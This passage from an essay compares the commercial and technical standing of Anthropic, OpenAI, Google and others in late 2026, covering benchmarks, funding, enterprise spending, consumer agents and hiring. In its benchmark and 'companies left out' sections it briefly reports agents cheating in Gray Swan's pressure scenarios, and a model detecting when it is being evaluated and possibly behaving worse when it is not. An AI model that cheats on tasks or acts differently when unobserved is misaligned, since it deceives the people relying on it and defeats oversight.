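| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup (November) | 70.3% | 79% | |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI (November) | 100% | | |
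| Epoch AI's own work tasks (17 November) | 65% | 82% | |
| Remote Labor Index (9 November) | about 21% (older GPT-6 Astra) | 41.3% | |
| Gray Swan, share of runs with cheating (early December; lower is better) | 0.8% | 4.1% | 8.0% |

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Frontier models scored below 1% when it launched in March. OpenAI was the first to score 100%, a result the test's organiser verified, but it used a setup adapted for its own models. Claude led OpenAI by almost nine points on the standard setup, which is the only fair way to compare them, according to scores Mowshowitz collected in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

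In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Fable's lead on these tasks may help explain why businesses spend more on Claude, since they buy models to do messy work.

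The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a professional did. Anthropic published these scores itself, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and compared its new model with OpenAI's previous one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, so Anthropic doubled its result with one new model. GPT-6.2 may have narrowed the gap.

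OpenAI's clearest lead is in honesty under pressure. The security startup Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least. This matters to companies that let agents work unsupervised. But OpenAI reported in its system card that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, so it may behave worse when it doesn't detect a test.

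Google released its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. It built the model for agents that run continuously and improved its programming and science abilities, according to 王 (2026) in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Carbon ranked first on one AI index at the time. Within three weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models. These results are good evidence that Anthropic has the best public model for difficult work, but they do little to show that Google has passed OpenAI.

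### Who can pay for the computing power

Google's parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.58 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is nearly as much as OpenAI expects to burn in all of 2026. But Alphabet's operations did not bring in enough cash to pay for its expansion.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets during the quarter, 121% of the cash its operations generated. Its free cash flow, which is operating cash minus that spending, was −$9.1 billion. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter. To meet its 2026 spending plan, it has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations again generate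 about $42 billion, it will be $21–31 billion short.

None of this means Alphabet is in trouble. In one quarter it raised almost three times as much from outside as OpenAI's autumn round had raised by mid-November. Google depends on investors and lenders like everyone else, but Pejic is right that it has an advantage, because they are much more willing to fund it.

The three companies have committed to spend similar amounts. The table shows each total divided by annualized third-quarter revenue. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's commitments, which extend past 2031.

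| | Commitments | Annualized revenue | Commitments ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $1.08tn | $510bn | 2 |
| Anthropic | $0.90tn | $68bn | 13 |
| OpenAI | about $1.15tn (April) | $40bn | 29 |

The totals cover different periods, and Alphabet's include its other businesses, but no reasonable correction for these differences would close a gap between 2 and 29. Anthropic is also much closer to OpenAI than to Google in the table. At its third-quarter rate, Alphabet would spend the $117 billion from Anthropic's listing in about seven months.

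OpenAI may have more computing power coming than Anthropic. Its 2025 partnerships were for more than 30 gigawatts, three times the minimum that Anthropic reportedly planned in early 2026. It is also developing a chip with Broadcom, called Jalapeño, to run trained models, and expects to start using it by the end of 2026, according to the venture capital firm Mayfield. Google has a long lead here, having used its own AI chips since 2015. But if OpenAI can pay for everything it has ordered, a shortage of chips is unlikely to push it out of the race.

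### Business customers

Pejic's best evidence concerns sales to businesses through APIs, which let customers send work to a model from their own software and pay for the amount they use. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) reports that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. Over the same period, OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

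Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the web page with its findings carries a banner congratulating Anthropic on its IPO. Morning Consult polled nearly 400 American decision-makers for the study between 8 and 26 September (岳, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, 2026). These respondents control over $4 billion of AI spending (观察者网, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*, 2026). That is only about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates businesses spend on using AI, so the market totals rely heavily on extrapolation.

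A few heavy users also strongly influence the results. The average company spent 2.5 times as much on AI as it had planned, but the median company spent only 1.2 times as much, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Adding or losing a handful of big Claude customers could shift the shares by several points.

The companies' accounts offer a rough check on Menlo's market-share estimates. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter. If businesses still provided 80% of that, as they did in January, Anthropic's business sales were about $13.6 billion. OpenAI's were around $5 billion by its own accounting, or $9 billion if its revenue is restated Anthropic's way and the whole increase comes from businesses. On these assumptions, Anthropic sold businesses between 1.5 and 2.7 times as much as OpenAI did. Menlo's estimates imply 1.8 times, which is believable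 despite its stake in Anthropic.

Other surveys from 2026 give different rankings, partly because they measure different things. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed technology chiefs at 100 very large companies in January for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out that Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, so each investor's survey put a company it had invested in first.

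In March, Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 respondents on which models their companies used and planned to keep using, according to SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now*. In August, VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly built their AI agents on, and 162 named one (Marshall, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 2026). The payments company Ramp can see which AI suppliers its business customers pay, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figures.

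| Measure, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using the models (March) | 56% | 48% | 40% |
| Main platform for agents (August) | 33% | 11% | 24% |
| Share of API spending (September) | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| Ramp customers paying the company (October) | 40.6% | 44.8% | |

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar numbers of business customers, but Anthropic's spend more. Kharazian found that 1% of Ramp's customers account for 80% of all Ramp customers' spending on the two companies, and that engineering teams do most of the spending. Anthropic's lead depends heavily on programmers at a few companies, who could switch if a better or cheaper model appeared. Pejic's claim that the gap is widening holds for the year to September, but in October spending on OpenAI's models grew 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's.

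Google trails OpenAI and Anthropic in adoption and API spending, though more companies chose Google than Anthropic as their main platform for agents. Pejic reasonably explains that Google sells much of its AI as part of its office software and cloud services, which API figures miss. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, but some of that revenue comes from renting computers to Anthropic, and a company that gets Gemini with its email may never use it. Counting bundled AI would also raise the standing of Microsoft, which relies heavily on other developers' models. Its Copilot had the widest adoption at large companies in July, according to Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026).

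Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November that businesses provided most of OpenAI's revenue, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. The charge that OpenAI neglected businesses is therefore out of date. He admitted that the first half of the year had been hard. Sales sped up in the third quarter after OpenAI introduced products such as GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, 吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*. Brockman's statement about revenue is compatible with Anthropic's 55%, since OpenAI can earn most of its money from businesses and still sell them less than Anthropic does.

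### Consumers and personal agents

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early December. The Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users by late October, a gain of 350 million in a year, according to Rijo. A weekly count leaves out some monthly users, so ChatGPT's lead in monthly users is at least 20% and probably a good deal larger.

Pejic says that this lead is "shrinking dramatically", but the user numbers for 2026 don't support him. Gemini grew by about 54% in a year. ChatGPT grew at about the same annual rate, from 900 million weekly users at the end of March to 1.2 billion about eight months later. Gemini's growth may even have slowed, since Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* had already reported the 950 million figure in July. But Gemini's daily users had tripled in the year to July, so people who already had the app were opening it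 more often.

Anthropic tends to report customers and spending rather than users, which makes Claude's popularity with the public harder to judge. If 20% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from individuals, they paid it about $3.4 billion, compared with around $5 billion for OpenAI. That gap is much smaller than most people would guess from ChatGPT's fame, but many of Claude's individual subscribers are probably programmers paying for a work tool.

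Companies are now competing to provide agents that run errands for people. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers to its more expensive plans, and on 2 December it opened them to anyone paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts its user has connected. Meta's rival agent is Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in six weeks, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

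OpenAI can offer Dots to nearly 100 million paying users, ten times Muse's early total, though neither number measures regular use of an agent. Rijo reports that Google plans to add agents to Search. Google already runs many people's email, calendars and phones, while OpenAI has to persuade users to connect those services. Google's control of distribution could therefore be more valuable for agents than it was for chatbots. So far this is only a reason to expect Google to gain ground. Meta, which Pejic leaves out, has a similar advantage through its social networks and messaging apps.

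### Hiring

OpenAI began rebuilding its sales leadership months before Anthropic listed. In August, Brockman told Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, that she would be leaving after eight months in the job, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Her successor, Dali Rajic, soon recruited Brian McCarthy from SpaceX to run worldwide sales, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*.

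The little recruitment news since the listing is about persuasion rather than pay. Fortune reported on 1 December that Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why. After this has happened five times, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it". Fortune linked this to safety concerns, which suggests that Anthropic is using its reputation to recruit and to pressure competitors.

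No prominent researcher appears to have publicly cited the listing as a reason for changing companies. It would be early for that, because many of Anthropic's staff could not yet sell their shares.

### The companies left out

Meta and SpaceX are hard to reconcile with Pejic's argument that capital and distribution decide the race. Both can sell shares to the public and own large data centres, and Meta also has billions of users. If he were right, both should be ahead of Anthropic, which took the lead in business sales without a stock-market listing or a mass audience. Pejic says only that Meta's and SpaceX's models lack influence.

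SpaceX's AI unit is growing quickly from a low base. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid it, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian sees a two-way race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and expects SpaceX, rather than Google, to become the third competitor. If SpaceX kept adding 2.2 points a month, it would reach OpenAI's current share in early 2028. Its model Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's tests, which could put off cautious customers. SpaceX has also agreed to rent computing power worth up to $6.3 billion to the startup Reflection AI, according to Mayfield, so it can profit from the AI boom even if Grok does not catch up.

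Chinese developers compete mainly on price. They publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Chinese models receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, including 61% for Moonshot AI's Kimi and 15% for DeepSeek, 岳 reports. Meta's Llama, the most popular Western open model, receives 7%. Open models handle 19% of the tokens businesses use but receive only 4% of the spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models.

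The price difference makes open models more dangerous to the leaders than their 4% share suggests. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) puts business use of open models at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, which implies roughly 12,400 trillion for closed models. If a tenth of the closed models' work moved to open models at these prices, Anthropic, OpenAI and other closed developers would lose about $870 million a month. Spending on open models would rise by only $160 million, and customers would save the difference.

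American companies are also building on the Chinese models. The coding company Cursor developed a product from one, 观察者网 reports. Only 10% of AI developers, however, did their own further training on a model in 2026. The best Chinese models remain some months behind the leading American models, but for routine work such as customer service, a model that was at the frontier last spring may be good enough.

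### What two weeks could have changed

Nearly all the evidence for a two-company race predates Anthropic's first day of trading. Menlo's survey ended in September. Epoch published its comparison on 17 November, two days before the shares began to trade, and both companies' new models were already available by then. In June, *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line* (Mawson, 2026) had described Anthropic as outpacing OpenAI in value and margins. Google built its chips, cloud and distribution over more than a decade.

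The listing gave Anthropic money to reserve more computing power, but Amodei estimates that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years. New capacity that Anthropic ordered in late November will therefore do little for its models before late 2027. Anthropic could rent existing capacity sooner, at a higher price. In the meantime, OpenAI will probably release several more models.

A faster effect could come through OpenAI's own decisions. In a 3 December memo, Brockman told staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's guiding measure, ahead of weekly users, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). This measure gives more weight to a dollar earned soon than to one earned later. He also told staff to plan around six months rather than two years.

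Brockman attributed the change to OpenAI's own plan to go public, which will bring more scrutiny of its results. The memo went out on the day The Wall Street Journal reported that revenue had stalled. Anthropic's published accounts give investors an obvious point of comparison, so its listing may have added to the pressure. Brockman promised to keep investing in frontier reasoning models and in long-term projects such as drug development. But researchers on two-year projects will now find it harder to get computing power than colleagues whose products can bring in money by summer.
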